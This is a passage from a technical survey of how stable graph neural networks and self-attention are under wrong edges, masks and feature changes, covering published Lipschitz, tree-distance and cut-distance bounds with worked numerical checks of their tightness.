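Let $\hat S=S+E$ be the shift operator with the error, and let the spectral norm of $E$ be at most $\varepsilon$. Their first theorem is

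$$\|H(\hat S)-H(S)\|\le C\left(1+\delta\sqrt N\right)\varepsilon+O(\varepsilon^2),$$

where the left side is the largest change in the output over all signals of length 1. The last term stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^2$.

The number $\delta$ measures how much the eigenvectors of the error $E$ differ from those of the graph matrix $S$. It equals $(\|U-V\|+1)^2-1$, where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of $E$ and the columns of $V$ are those of $S$. The proof splits $E$ into two parts. The first has the same eigenvectors as $S$, so it changes only the eigenvalues and contributes $C\varepsilon$ to the bound. The second has norm at most $\delta\varepsilon$ and changes the eigenvectors. The proof adds up the second part's effects on all $N$ components of the signal as if none could cancel, which produces the factor $\sqrt N$.

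Since $\|U-V\|$ cannot exceed 2, $\delta$ is at most 8. When a single edge is flipped, the error matrix has two eigenvectors concentrated on the endpoints of that edge. The eigenvectors of a large graph are often spread over many nodes, which makes them nearly perpendicular to these two. Nearly perpendicular unit vectors are about $\sqrt2$ apart, so in such a graph even a single flip makes $\delta$ at least about 4.8.

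An absolute error of 0.1 matters little for an edge of weight 10 and a great deal for one of weight 0.1. Gama and colleagues therefore also study relative errors, of the form $\hat S=S+ES+SE$ with $\|E\|\le\varepsilon$. For these they need integral Lipschitz filters, which satisfy

$$|h(\lambda_2)-h(\lambda_1)|\le C\,\frac{|\lambda_2-\lambda_1|}{|\lambda_1+\lambda_2|/2}.$$

The bound then becomes $2C(1+\delta\sqrt N)\varepsilon$, again plus a remainder. If $E$ is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, the leading term shrinks to $2C\varepsilon$, which does not depend on the size of the graph.

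This last case is narrow. With a diagonal $E$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it covers graphs in which every edge weight has risen by between 18% and 20%, or fallen by a similarly uniform percentage. It fits errors from an instrument with the wrong scale, but not a false citation, because rescaling never turns a zero into an edge. Even the general relative model can't produce an edge between two nodes if neither has any edges, whatever $E$ is.

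For a whole network, let every hidden layer have $F$ features and let each filter change by at most $\Delta\varepsilon$. With $L$ layers, one input feature and one output feature, the output changes by at most

$$\Delta\,L\,F^{L-1}\,\varepsilon+O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The telescoping argument again gives the factor $L$. The factor $F^{L-1}$ arises because each new feature is a sum of $F$ filter outputs, whose errors could all point the same way. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna, 2019) proves the version with one feature per layer, where only the factor $L$ remains.

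### What a flat response costs

An integral Lipschitz filter can change quickly near zero but must be almost flat at large eigenvalues. To pass a component with eigenvalue 0.1 in full and block one with eigenvalue 1.1, it needs a constant $C$ of at least 0.6. To do the same with eigenvalues 100 and 101, it needs at least 100.5. A filter that is merely Lipschitz needs $C=1$ in both cases.

A simple rescaling shows why the restriction is needed. If all edge weights rise by 1%, so that $\hat S=1.01\,S$, the eigenvectors stay the same and each eigenvalue grows by 1%, so an eigenvalue of 100 becomes 101. A filter that passes components at 100 and blocks them at 101 now blocks a component that it used to pass. Gama and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to show that no linear filter can both be stable under relative errors and pick out single features at large eigenvalues.

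Gama and colleagues argue that a neural network can avoid the conflict by using its nonlinear function. For the two linked nodes, ReLU turns the signal $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, which is the sum of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, with eigenvalue 0, and $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, with eigenvalue 2. Part of the information has moved to a low eigenvalue, where a stable filter in the next layer can use it. The argument is plausible, but the theorems cover only stability and don't establish how much information is preserved. Gama and colleagues note that the part at low eigenvalues is usually weaker and spread over a wide band, so the next layer needs many filters to collect it. Adding filters increases $F$, and the bound grows with $F^{L-1}$.

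For many common networks the conflict is mild. The eigenvalues of Kipf and Welling's normalised matrix lie between $-1$ and 1, and on that interval every Lipschitz filter is also integral Lipschitz with the same constant. The difference between the two conditions matters for the plain adjacency matrix and the plain Laplacian, whose largest eigenvalues grow with the degrees.

Training alone does not produce integral Lipschitz filters with a small $C$. In their paper on relative perturbations, Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna therefore add a penalty to the training objective, equal to a chosen weight times the largest value of $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$ over an interval of eigenvalues. If the weight is too large, all coefficients go to zero. The filter then outputs zero for every input, which makes it perfectly stable but useless.

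### The size of the bound

For a graph with 2,500 nodes and the general limit $\delta=8$, $1+\delta\sqrt N$ is 401. A network with three layers and 32 features per layer contributes a factor of $3\times32^2=3{,}072$. The product of these factors is 1,231,872, so the bound on the change in the output is more than 1.2 million times $C\varepsilon$. For relative errors, the bound is twice as large.

The bound does slightly better when compared with the largest possible change. By the same estimates, an input of length 1 gives an output of length at most $32^2=1{,}024$, so two outputs can differ by at most 2,048. The number of features therefore does not affect this comparison, and the bound becomes vacuous once $C\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1/600. With Kipf and Welling's matrix and the simple response $h(\lambda)=\lambda$, the constant $C$ is 1. Adding an edge between two papers with three links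 each changes one entry of the matrix by 0.2, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.2, more than a hundred times that threshold.

The bound is loose for the same simple filter, $h(\lambda)=\lambda$. This filter is $S$ itself, so its change is exactly $E$, which has norm $\varepsilon$, while the theorem's bound is $401\varepsilon$.

Gama and colleagues tested their theory on film recommendations. They built a graph of 1,582 films, linking each to the ten others with the most similar ratings. Each signal contained one user's ratings from 1 to 5, with 0 for unrated films, and the task was to predict the user's rating for *Star Wars*. They compared a linear filter, a network with one filter layer of 64 features, and the same network trained to have integral Lipschitz filters. On the intact graph, the typical errors were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83 rating points, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy in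 this task.

In one experiment they rescaled the edges almost uniformly, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 1. Small errors had almost no effect on any of the three models, and under larger ones the integral Lipschitz network changed least. In a second experiment, with more realistic errors, they trained the models on a graph estimated from 90% of the training ratings and ran them on graphs estimated from smaller shares, down to 10%. The output of the integral Lipschitz network changed about a tenth as much as that of the unrestricted network, which was slightly more stable than the linear filter.

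The experiments support the advice to keep filters flat, but the numerical bound was far above the observed changes. Gama and colleagues call the bound "not tight" and attribute this to the eigenvector term, which has to hold for all graphs. With 1,582 nodes and $\delta=8$, the bound for relative errors is 638 times $C\varepsilon$ per feature, but no feature can change by more than 2, so the bound is vacuous once $C\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.0031.

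### Why a remainder rules out a certificate

A small leading term would not certify robustness by itself, because nobody has calculated the size of the remainder. The remainder's constant depends on the graph and the curvature of the filter's response, and can be large. In the special case with the leading term $2C\varepsilon$, the proof moves a term of $2C\sqrt N\varepsilon^2$ into the remainder. With 2,500 nodes, this term is larger than the leading one whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.02.

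The approximation has a more basic problem for edge flips in a plain adjacency matrix. The smallest possible error is a single flip, which has $\varepsilon=1$, so $\varepsilon^2$ is as large as $\varepsilon$ and the error cannot be made smaller to improve the approximation.

A short calculation gives a bound without a remainder. Let $\hat v_j$ and $\hat\lambda_j$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\hat S$. Writing the change in the filter in terms of both sets of eigenvectors gives

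$$\|H(\hat S)-H(S)\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(h(\hat\lambda_j)-h(\lambda_i)\right)^2(v_i^\top\hat v_j)^2\le C^2\sum_{i,j}(\hat\lambda_j-\lambda_i)^2(v_i^\top\hat v_j)^2=C^2\|E\|_F^2.$$

The last step applies the first in reverse, with $h(\lambda)=\lambda$. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and $r$ edge flips change $2r$ entries of the adjacency matrix by 1 each. A Lipschitz filter therefore changes by at most $C\sqrt{2r}$ in spectral norm, regardless of graph size. For one flip this bound is $1.41\,C$, compared with $401\,C$ for the leading term above.

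This bound is sound if $C$ limits the slope on an interval containing the eigenvalues of every graph in the perturbation set, not just those of the received graph. For the three-layer network with 32 features, degrees of at most 10 and the response $h(\lambda)=\lambda/10$, one flip changes the output by at most 434, about a fifth of the possible 2,048.

The bound still gives little information about a single label, because it covers the change at all nodes together and one node might receive all of it. If each of the 2,500 nodes has the input value 1, the signal has length 50 and the bound grows to about 21,700, although the score of one node can still change by at most 2,048. The node-by-node sum for averaging networks avoids this looseness because it does not add up the features of distant nodes.

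### The average over signals

All these bounds hold for the worst signal of a given length. Real data may never contain anything like it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead compute the average change over a distribution of signals. Let $E_g=H(S)-H(\hat S)$ be the change in the filter, and let $K$ be the second-moment matrix, whose entry $K_{uv}$ is the average of the product $x_ux_v$. Then

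$$\mathbb E\,\|E_gx\|^2=\sum_{u,v}\mathbb E[x_ux_v]\,(E_g^\top E_g)_{uv}=\langle K,\,E_g^\top E_g\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula is exact. It needs no small error, no eigenvectors and no assumption about the distribution beyond $K$, which one can estimate from past signals.

Signals of length 1 that point in all directions equally often have $K=I/N$, so the average squared change is $\|E_g\|_F^2/N$. The worst case is $\|E_g\|^2$. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random signals of length 1 on a network of friendships among the 34 members of a university karate club, and found the worst-case value much too pessimistic. By these formulas, if the filter is the adjacency matrix and one edge is wrong, the worst squared change is 1 and the average is $2/34$, or about 0.06. On a graph as large as Cora,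 the average would be about 0.0007.

An average does not bound the change for each individual signal. Zhang and colleagues recover part of that guarantee with Markov's inequality, which implies that at most 5% of signals can have a squared change of 20 times the average or more. In the karate club, 20 times the average is 1.18, which exceeds the worst case of 1, so the inequality adds nothing. On a graph of Cora's size, 20 times the average is 0.015, so at least 95% of random signals of length 1 change by less than 0.12.

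The average suits a sensor network that processes new measurements every hour on the same graph, but the librarian has one fixed set of papers and words and doesn't know the graph. Neither her features nor the false citation is random, and an attacker who controls some of the features can choose them to be far from average. The formula also takes the wrong graph as given, whereas a certificate would need the largest value of $\langle K,E_g^\top E_g\rangle$ over the whole perturbation set.

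For networks with several layers, Zhang and colleagues publish an upper bound on the average squared change, but it is too small because their proof squares a sum of two errors and leaves out the cross term. A graph of four nodes, all linked to each other, contradicts the bound. Let the filter be a third of the adjacency matrix, use two layers with ReLU and weights of 1, and give every node the value ½. Removing two edges that share no node makes each layer shrink the signal to two thirds, so the output falls from ½ to 2/9 at every node. Summed over the nodes, the squared change is 25/81, or 0.31, while the published bound is 2/9, or 0.22.

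Multiplying the bound by the number of layers, $L$, corrects it, because the square of a sum of $L$ terms is at most $L$ times the sum of their squares. The corrected bound is only slightly better than the worst-case bound that Kenlay, Thanou and Dong proved in 2021. Zhang and colleagues report that, for signals of length 1, the worst-case bound contains the factor $L^2\|E_g\|^2$. The corrected average-case bound replaces this factor with $L(L-1)\|E_g\|^2+L\langle K,E_g^\top E_g\rangle$. Knowledge of the data enters only through the first layer, so with five layers it can lower the bound by at most a fifth.

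### Which edges matter

For simple filters, the exact formula shows which wrong edges do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues work this out for two cases. In one, the filter is the adjacency matrix, and each flipped pair $u,v$ contributes $K_{uu}+K_{vv}$. Two flipped pairs that share a node, $u,v$ and $u,v'$, contribute a further $2K_{vv'}$ if both are additions or both are deletions, and $-2K_{vv'}$ otherwise.

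Suppose every node has an average squared value of 1. Two false edges that share no node then cause an average squared change of 4. If they share a node and their other endpoints have similar values ($K_{vv'}=0.5$), the change is 5, because the errors reinforce each other at the shared node. If $K_{vv'}=-0.5$, the errors partly cancel there and the change is 3.

If the filter is the Laplacian, a flip contributes $2R(u,v)$, where $R(u,v)$ is the average of $(x_u-x_v)^2$. A false edge therefore has no effect if its two nodes have equal values, and its effect grows as the values differ more. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that flips at a shared node do the most harm if they are all additions or all deletions. This can fail because it relies on a triangle inequality that squared differences can violate. For example, if the shared node has the value 1 and the other two have 0 and 2, two additions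 cancel at the shared node and cause a squared change of 2, while one addition and one deletion cause a squared change of 6.

The ranking of errors by their worst case over signals differs from the ranking by their average. When $m$ flips change the adjacency matrix, the squared spectral norm of the change is 1 if no two flips share a node and $m$ if all of them meet at one node. The Frobenius norm is the same in both cases. Minimising the worst case therefore means guarding against concentrated errors, even if they affect only a few nodes.

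Zhang and colleagues compared the two criteria by using each to choose harmful flips. With 1,000 flips on Cora, the accuracy of a graph convolutional network fell from 80.1% to 77.9% when they maximised the average change, to 78.5% when they maximised the worst-case change, following an earlier method by Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, and to 78.3% with random flips. A network that sums over neighbours without normalisation lost much more accuracy under the average criterion, falling from 74.9% to 56.7%. Its accuracy fell to 73.8% under the worst-case criterion and to 71.8% with random flips.

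On Cora, the flips that looked worst over all possible signals did less harm than random ones, probably because the signals they would disturb most look little like the word lists of real papers. None of these figures is a certificate, since the search for harmful flips is only approximate. The first network's small loss does not show that it is robust, because the attack aimed at the total change over the whole graph. The search on Cora in the first section lowered accuracy by ten points with only one deletion per paper.

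### Random changes to the edges

Some graph errors are random. In a wireless sensor network, the sensors compute the filter together by passing messages over radio links, which sometimes fail. Gao, Isufi and Ribeiro (2021), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations*, model this by letting each link fail independently with the same probability $q$. Every multiplication by the shift operator uses a new random graph, so the term $S^2x$ becomes $S_2S_1x$. They train the network on the intact graph and prove that the expected change in its output when links fail is at most a constant times $q$. The constant grows with the number of layers and features, so wider and deeper networks are again less stable.

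The result does not require the change in the graph to be small, which matters because random failures can remove many links at once. A sum over four neighbours illustrates the linear growth. If each neighbour has the value 1, the sum falls by $4q$ on average, or 0.04 for a failure probability of 1%. This average does not limit the error in a single case, since the sum is unchanged in 96% of cases and falls by at least 1, a quarter of its value, in the other 4%.

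Other researchers use small-perturbation analysis, which approximates the effect of a few added or deleted edges on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Adding an edge between $u$ and $v$ raises a Laplacian eigenvalue with unit eigenvector $z$ by about $(z_u-z_v)^2$. An edge between two otherwise almost separate groups therefore strongly affects the low eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors differ between the groups. The approximation is accurate only if the shift is small compared with the distance to the neighbouring eigenvalues, so it has the same weakness as the first-order bounds.

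Independent failures are a reasonable model for radio links with separate sources of interference, but not for a storm that disables all links in one region. A link that fails in one step of the computation may work in the next, so part of the error averages out. Recording errors do not average out this way, because a citation missing from a database is missing in every layer.

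## Distances between graphs suited to message passing

Every bound so far multiplies a constant by some measure of the structural error, such as the number of edge flips or a norm of the change in the shift operator. The choice of measure matters as much as the constant, because no finite constant works if two graphs can be arbitrarily close while the network's outputs on them stay far apart. A bound that holds will still greatly overstate the change in output if the graphs are far apart but the network gives the same output on both.

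Two triangles and a ring of six nodes illustrate the second problem. Turning the triangles into the ring takes four edge flips, because one edge must be deleted from each triangle and two new edges added to join the resulting paths. If all nodes have the same features, a message passing network gives both graphs the same output, because every node has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours, and so on. The Weisfeiler–Leman test, which compares graphs by colouring every node and repeatedly updating each colour based on the node's own colour and those of its neighbours, cannot distinguish them either. No message passing network can distinguish two graphs that this test cannot, so a suitable distance between the two triangles and the ring should be zero.

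### Computation trees

Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, construct a distance between graphs from the steps of the network's calculation. They start at a node $v$, attach its neighbours as children and the neighbours' neighbours as grandchildren, and continue. $v$ appears again among its own grandchildren because messages also travel back. The result is the computation tree of $v$, which needs $L+1$ levels for a network with $L$ layers.

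To compare two trees, one first compares the features of their roots. One then pairs the subtrees below one root with those below the other so that the total cost is as low as possible, which is an optimal transport problem. If one root has fewer children, blank trees, which are single nodes with zero features, make up the difference. For trees with $D$ levels, the tree distance is

$$\mathrm{TD}(T,T')=\|x-x'\|+w(D)\,\min_{\pi}\sum_i \mathrm{TD}\big(T_i,T'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

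where $x$ and $x'$ are the root features, $T_i$ and $T'_i$ the subtrees after padding, and $\pi$ a pairing. The weight $w(D)$ determines how much the subtrees count. The same formula gives the distances between subtrees, down to the leaves, where only the features remain. The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) between two graphs is the cost of the cheapest pairing of all their computation trees, again with blank trees if one graph has fewer nodes.

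### A path that loses an edge

Suppose three nodes in a row, $a$–$b$–$c$, each have the single feature 1, and the edge between $b$ and $c$ is deleted. For a two-layer network, the trees have three levels, and Chuang and Jegelka's theorem requires the weights $w(3)=2$ and $w(2)=\tfrac12$. All roots have the feature 1, so only the lost subtrees add to the distance. A lost leaf is at distance 1 from a blank tree.

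| Node | What its tree loses | Tree distance | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | one leaf, two steps from the root | $2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=1$ | 5, 4 |
| $b$ | the child $c$ with one leaf | $2\,(1+\tfrac12)=3$ | 7, 4 |
| $c$ | the child $b$ with two leaves | $2\,(1+\tfrac12\cdot2)=4$ | 5, 1 |

Pairing each node with itself costs $1+3+4=8$. The other pairings cost 8 as well, so the TMD is 8.

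The last column shows the outputs of a two-layer network in which each layer adds a node's feature to those of its neighbours. The total output falls from 17 to 9, also a change of 8, and the change at each node equals its tree distance.

### The bound for a graph isomorphism network

The simple network in the table is a special case of the graph isomorphism network, which classifies whole graphs and computes

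$$z_v^{(l)}=\phi^{(l)}\Big(z_v^{(l-1)}+\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}z_u^{(l-1)}\Big),\qquad h(G)=\phi^{(L+1)}\Big(\sum_v z_v^{(L)}\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal N(v)$ contains the neighbours of $v$, and each $\phi^{(l)}$ is a learned function with Lipschitz constant $K_l$. Chuang and Jegelka prove that

$$|h(G)-h(G')|\le K_1K_2\cdots K_{L+1}\cdot\mathrm{TMD}(G,G').$$

In a network with $L$ layers, a node $k$ steps below the root has weight $\binom Lk$, so with four layers the weights by level are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. This is because information that travels $k$ steps moves in $k$ of the layers and stays in place in the others, and there are $\binom Lk$ ways to choose the layers in which it moves.

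The theorem should also require that the functions $\phi^{(1)},\dots,\phi^{(L)}$ map zero to zero, because its proof treats the hidden features of a blank tree as zero in every layer. If the first layer of the network in the table adds a bias of 1, removing the edge changes the network's output by 10, although the TMD is still 8.

Chuang and Jegelka also claim the same bound for networks that average over neighbours, using a distance that averages the matching costs. This fails when the number of neighbours changes, because adding a zero lowers an average but leaves a sum unchanged. Suppose node $a$ in the path has feature 1 and the other two nodes have 0.01. With one averaging layer, deleting the edge between $b$ and $c$ changes the mean output by about 0.16, while the distance is 0.005. As the two small features approach zero, the distance does too, but the output still changes by about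 1/6, so no constant factor can make the bound hold.

Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, pad with a fixed vector outside the range of possible features. A missing neighbour then always adds at least a fixed amount to the distance, which gives a finite constant even for layers with biases. If features are bounded and neighbourhoods are limited in size, the padding would also give a finite constant for averages.

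For a dropped edge between $u$ and $v$, Chuang and Jegelka bound the TMD without any matching. With trees of $D$ levels,

$$\mathrm{TMD}(G,G')\le\sum_{l=1}^{D-1}\lambda_{l+1}\Big(n_l(v)\,\|T_u^{D-l}\|+n_l(u)\,\|T_v^{D-l}\|\Big).$$

Here $n_l(v)$ is the number of nodes at level $l$ of the tree of $v$, $T_u^{k}$ is the tree of $u$ with $k$ levels, $\|T\|$ is the distance of $T$ from a blank tree, and $\lambda_l$ is the product of the weights above level $l$. Each copy of $v$ in a computation tree loses a subtree that starts at $u$, and each copy of $u$ loses one that starts at $v$. If a node $v$ is removed, a similar bound adds up the sizes of all the subtrees that start at $v$, so the bound is largest for well-connected nodes.

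With two layers and features of length 1, the edge bound is $4+2(d_u+d_v)$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of the edge's endpoints. For the path, the bound is 10 and the exact value is 8, because the bound counts some lost subtrees twice. For an edge between a hub with 98 links and a node with no other link, the bound is 202 and the exact value is at least 200. Both errors flip a single edge, but the TMD is about 25 times larger for the second.

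These formulas can certify labels. Deleting edges only shrinks the trees, so the sum of the $r$ largest edge bounds in the received graph limits how much any $r$ deletions can change the score. In a graph of 20 nodes with three links each, again with two layers and features of length 1, the score is at most 320 and one deletion changes it by at most 16, ignoring the constants $K_l$. If the sign of the score decides the class, the label is safe against one deletion whenever the score exceeds 5% of its limit. However, a trained network may produce scores far below that limit.

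For predictions about single nodes, the proof uses the tree distance between a node's two computation trees. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) develops related distances for nodes and links and proves a Lipschitz property for networks whose pooling step satisfies a condition on sums.

### Measured correlations and running times

Chuang and Jegelka trained graph isomorphism networks of different depths on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The difference between a network's outputs for random pairs of molecules correlated strongly with the TMD but only weakly with the Wasserstein Weisfeiler–Leman distance. This older measure compares node features after repeated averaging and so loses the structure of the trees.

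They also dropped nodes and edges at random and changed node features. The Lipschitz bound stayed above the observed changes in output and was reasonably tight. They estimated the Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of output change to TMD among pairs of graphs in a sample, rather than using the product of layer constants. The experiment supports the choice of distance, but it does not certify robustness because a pair outside the sample could have a larger ratio.

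The TMD also helps predict errors on new data. When training used carcinogenicity labels for one group of rodents and testing used the others, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the TMD between the groups and 0.49 with the older distance. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) uses a generalised TMD between training and test graphs to bound the error on the test graphs.

Computing the TMD requires solving a small matching problem for every pair of nodes at every level and a large one at the end. One comparison took 0.34 seconds for molecules with about 30 nodes. For graphs with an average of 284 nodes and 716 edges, it took 32 seconds, or 24 with parallel processing, compared with 8 for the older distance. At 32 seconds per comparison, checking the deletion of each edge in such a graph would take over six hours, and checking every pair of deletions would take about 95 days.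 A certificate for more than one flip therefore has to rely on the formulas for dropped edges.

### The cut distance

Levie (2023), in *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks*, uses a distance made for large graphs. Divide a unit square into $n\times n$ cells, one for each entry of the adjacency matrix, and give each cell the value 0 or 1. This turns the graph into a function on the square. A graphon is any symmetric function $W(x,y)$ on the square with values between 0 and 1, and a graphon-signal adds a feature $f(x)$ for every point $x$ between 0 and 1. The cut norm of the difference between two graphons is

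$$\|W-V\|_\square=\sup_{U,S\subseteq[0,1]}\left|\int_{U\times S}\big(W(x,y)-V(x,y)\big)\,dx\,dy\right|.$$

The cut distance compares two graphs with the same $n$ nodes. For a given numbering of the nodes, one finds the two groups of nodes for which the number of links between them differs most from one graph to the other, and divides that difference by $n^2$. The cut distance is the smallest such value over all ways of renumbering one graph's nodes.

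In cut distance, extra and missing edges within the same groups cancel, so two graphs are close if they look like samples from the same random model. For example, two random graphs with 1,000 nodes, in which each pair is linked with probability ½, disagree on about 250,000 pairs, but their cut distance is typically below 0.05. Levie criticises distances that count differing edges because they place such graphs far apart even though a network may give almost identical outputs for them.

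His theorem covers networks that divide each sum over neighbours by $n$, the number of nodes in the whole graph. For a network $\Theta$ with $T$ layers,

$$\|\Theta(W,f)-\Theta(V,g)\|_\square\le L_\Theta\big(\|W-V\|_\square+\|f-g\|_\square\big).$$

The constant $L_\Theta$ allows for biases but grows exponentially with $T$. *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (Rauchwerger and Levie, 2025) extends the result to directed graphs, several features per node and networks with a single output for the whole graph. *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks* (2025) proves a Lipschitz property for a more expressive class of networks, but the constant can become very large and is probably not tight.

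Levie also bounds the expected distance between a graphon-signal and a random sample of $k$ nodes from it by $15/\sqrt{\log k}$. Two graphons are never more than 1 apart, but this bound falls below 1 only for samples of more than $10^{67}$ nodes, even with logarithms to base 2. Levie names this very slow convergence as the main limitation of his theory.

The cut distance is too coarse for sparse graphs. Deleting all 5,429 citations in Cora moves the graph by only 0.0015 in cut distance, and adding one false citation moves it by less than a millionth. The networks in the theorem are equally insensitive. If a Cora paper has four neighbours with features of at most 1, they contribute at most 0.0015 in total after division by the number of papers, 2,708. Amran, Gilat and Levie (2026) point out in *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* that such a network gives roughly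 the same output for all sparse graphs. Multiplying the messages by $n$ would restore their size but also raise the Lipschitz constant by about a factor of $n$ in each layer.

The cut norm of the output also averages over all nodes, so one node can change by up to $n$ times the bound. A single flip has a cut norm of $2/n^2$, so one node can change by up to $2L_\Theta/n$. With $L_\Theta=2$, this already equals the most that four neighbours can contribute in one layer.

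### Hölder bounds and lower bounds

Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant but satisfy a weaker condition. Davidson and Dym consider bounds of the form

$$c\,d(G,G')^{\alpha}\le\|f(G)-f(G')\|\le C\,d(G,G')^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ the right-hand side is the usual Lipschitz bound. The square root has infinite slope at zero and satisfies the bound only with $\beta=\tfrac12$. A bound with $\beta=\tfrac12$ can still certify a label, but halving the permitted change in the output reduces the permitted distance to a quarter.

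All the networks that Davidson and Dym study satisfy $\beta=1$ with respect to the TMD. The lower bound on the left-hand side is harder to satisfy. It matters for certificates because it limits how much the Lipschitz bound can overstate the change. If both sides hold with exponent 1, the overstatement is at most a factor of $C/c$.

When a network sums over neighbours, its outputs can differ by much less than the distance between its inputs. Suppose one node has neighbours with the values $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and another has neighbours with $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. Each node subtracts a bias $b$ from its neighbours' values, applies ReLU to each result and adds them up. If $b$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, both sums are zero. If $b$ is at most $-2\varepsilon$, both are $-2b$. The sums can differ only if $b$ lies between these limits, which for a random bias has a probability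 proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the squared difference is then of order $\varepsilon^2$. The average squared difference is therefore of order $\varepsilon^3$, so the root-mean-square difference is of order $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, while the distance is of order $\varepsilon$.

The exponent gets worse with depth. For networks with $K$ layers and random weights, again measured by the average squared difference, Davidson and Dym prove that $\alpha$ is at least $1+(K+1)/2$ with ReLU and at least $2^{K+1}$ with smooth activation functions. For two layers, these bounds are 2.5 and 8, so the output difference for the worst pairs of graphs at a distance of 0.1 can be of order 0.003 with ReLU and $10^{-8}$ with a smooth function.

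Even after training, graph isomorphism networks, graph convolutional networks and three other standard designs scored 50%, no better than guessing, on pairs of trees constructed to be hard to separate. A network that sorts the neighbours' values before weighting them scored 100%. Davidson and Dym prove $\alpha=\beta=1$ for this network, but the lower bound holds only on average over random weights. The sorting network's accuracy on MUTAG was 91.0%, compared with 89.4% for the graph isomorphism network, a small difference given standard deviations of about six points.

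*Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) presents a message passing network with Lipschitz bounds in both directions for suitable graph distances. In tests that required passing information across a graph, it kept 100% accuracy at every tested range, up to 15 steps. The lower bound also has a drawback for robustness, because every structural error at a positive distance must change the network's final features by at least $c$ times that distance, where $c$ is the lower Lipschitz constant. A later layer can still remove the change, so the label need not be fragile.

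Amran and colleagues address the gap between sparse and dense graphs by treating a graph as an operator that acts on signals. Their framework covers graphs of all sizes, but for networks that sum over neighbours it requires a common limit on node degrees. They prove a Lipschitz bound for a distance that compares how two graphs act on signals. For a coarser distance based on computation trees, closer to the TMD, they prove only uniform equicontinuity, which is weaker than a Hölder bound. It guarantees that the output changes by less than any chosen tolerance if the input graphs are close enough, and that the same degree of closeness is enough for all networks of a given depth with the same limit on their layer constants. Uniform equicontinuity alone does not specify how close the graphs must be, so it cannot be used to calculate a certified radius.

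## Wrong masks in attention and feature selection

Attention masks and feature masks can be wrong, just as graphs can. But most published bounds for attention assume the mask is correct and limit how far the output moves when the features change. A wrong mask needs a separate calculation because it changes which vectors enter the average, even if every feature is correct.

### Changing the features under a fixed mask

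Self-attention replaces the feature vector of each position with a weighted average. For position $i$, the layer computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and averages:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The value vector $v_j=Vx_j$ is a learned linear function of the features $x_j$. In the standard version, the score is a dot product, $s_{ij}=x_i^\top A\,x_j$, with a learned matrix $A$. The mask sets the scores of forbidden positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. The remaining weights depend on the features, whereas a graph network that averages over neighbours gives them all the same weight.

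Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that, because of this dependence, dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose three positions each have one feature, with values 0, 100 and −100, and $A=V=1$. The first position's scores are all zero, so it weights the three positions equally and its output is 0. If its feature rises to 0.01, its scores become approximately 0, 1 and −1, and its output rises to 57.5. If the other two features were 10 and −10, the same change would raise the output only to 0.67. When the first position's feature is zero, the output's rate of change increases with the variance of the features, which has no upper limit.

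Kim and colleagues propose an alternative, L2 attention, in which the score is the negative squared distance between two positions after a learned linear map. Measured by the largest single entry, its Lipschitz constant is at most a product of weight norms and the factor

$$4c+\frac1{\sqrt k},\qquad\text{where } c\,e^{c+1}=N-1.$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions and $k$ is the number of features that each attention unit handles, which is 64 in the paper's experiments. The factor grows more slowly than $4\log N$. A mask can tighten the bound, because $N$ then only needs to count the positions that a given position may use, provided that position may also use itself. The factor is 17.8 for 1,000 positions and 4.8 with a mask that leaves 11 positions.

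Dot-product attention does have a finite constant if the features are bounded, and the normalisation layers in transformers keep them so. For $n$ positions with feature vectors of length at most $R$, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove the bound

$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

With the causal mask of text generators, under which each position uses only itself and earlier positions, the $4n+1$ in the bound becomes $n+1$. With 100 positions and $\|V\|=\|A\|=R=1$, the bound is 38.8 without the mask and 24.6 with it.

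Trained networks have much larger weights. The values that Castin and colleagues report for the language models BERT and GPT-2 on real text imply that $\|A\|R^2$ is at least about 100, which raises the masked bound to $1{,}741\,\|V\|$. Every output is an average of vectors no longer than $\|V\|R$, so the outputs at 100 positions can change by at most $20\,\|V\|R$ in total. The bound is therefore vacuous once the features change by more than about 1% of $R$. A feature mask that wrongly sets the whole vector at one position to zero can change the features by as much as $R$.

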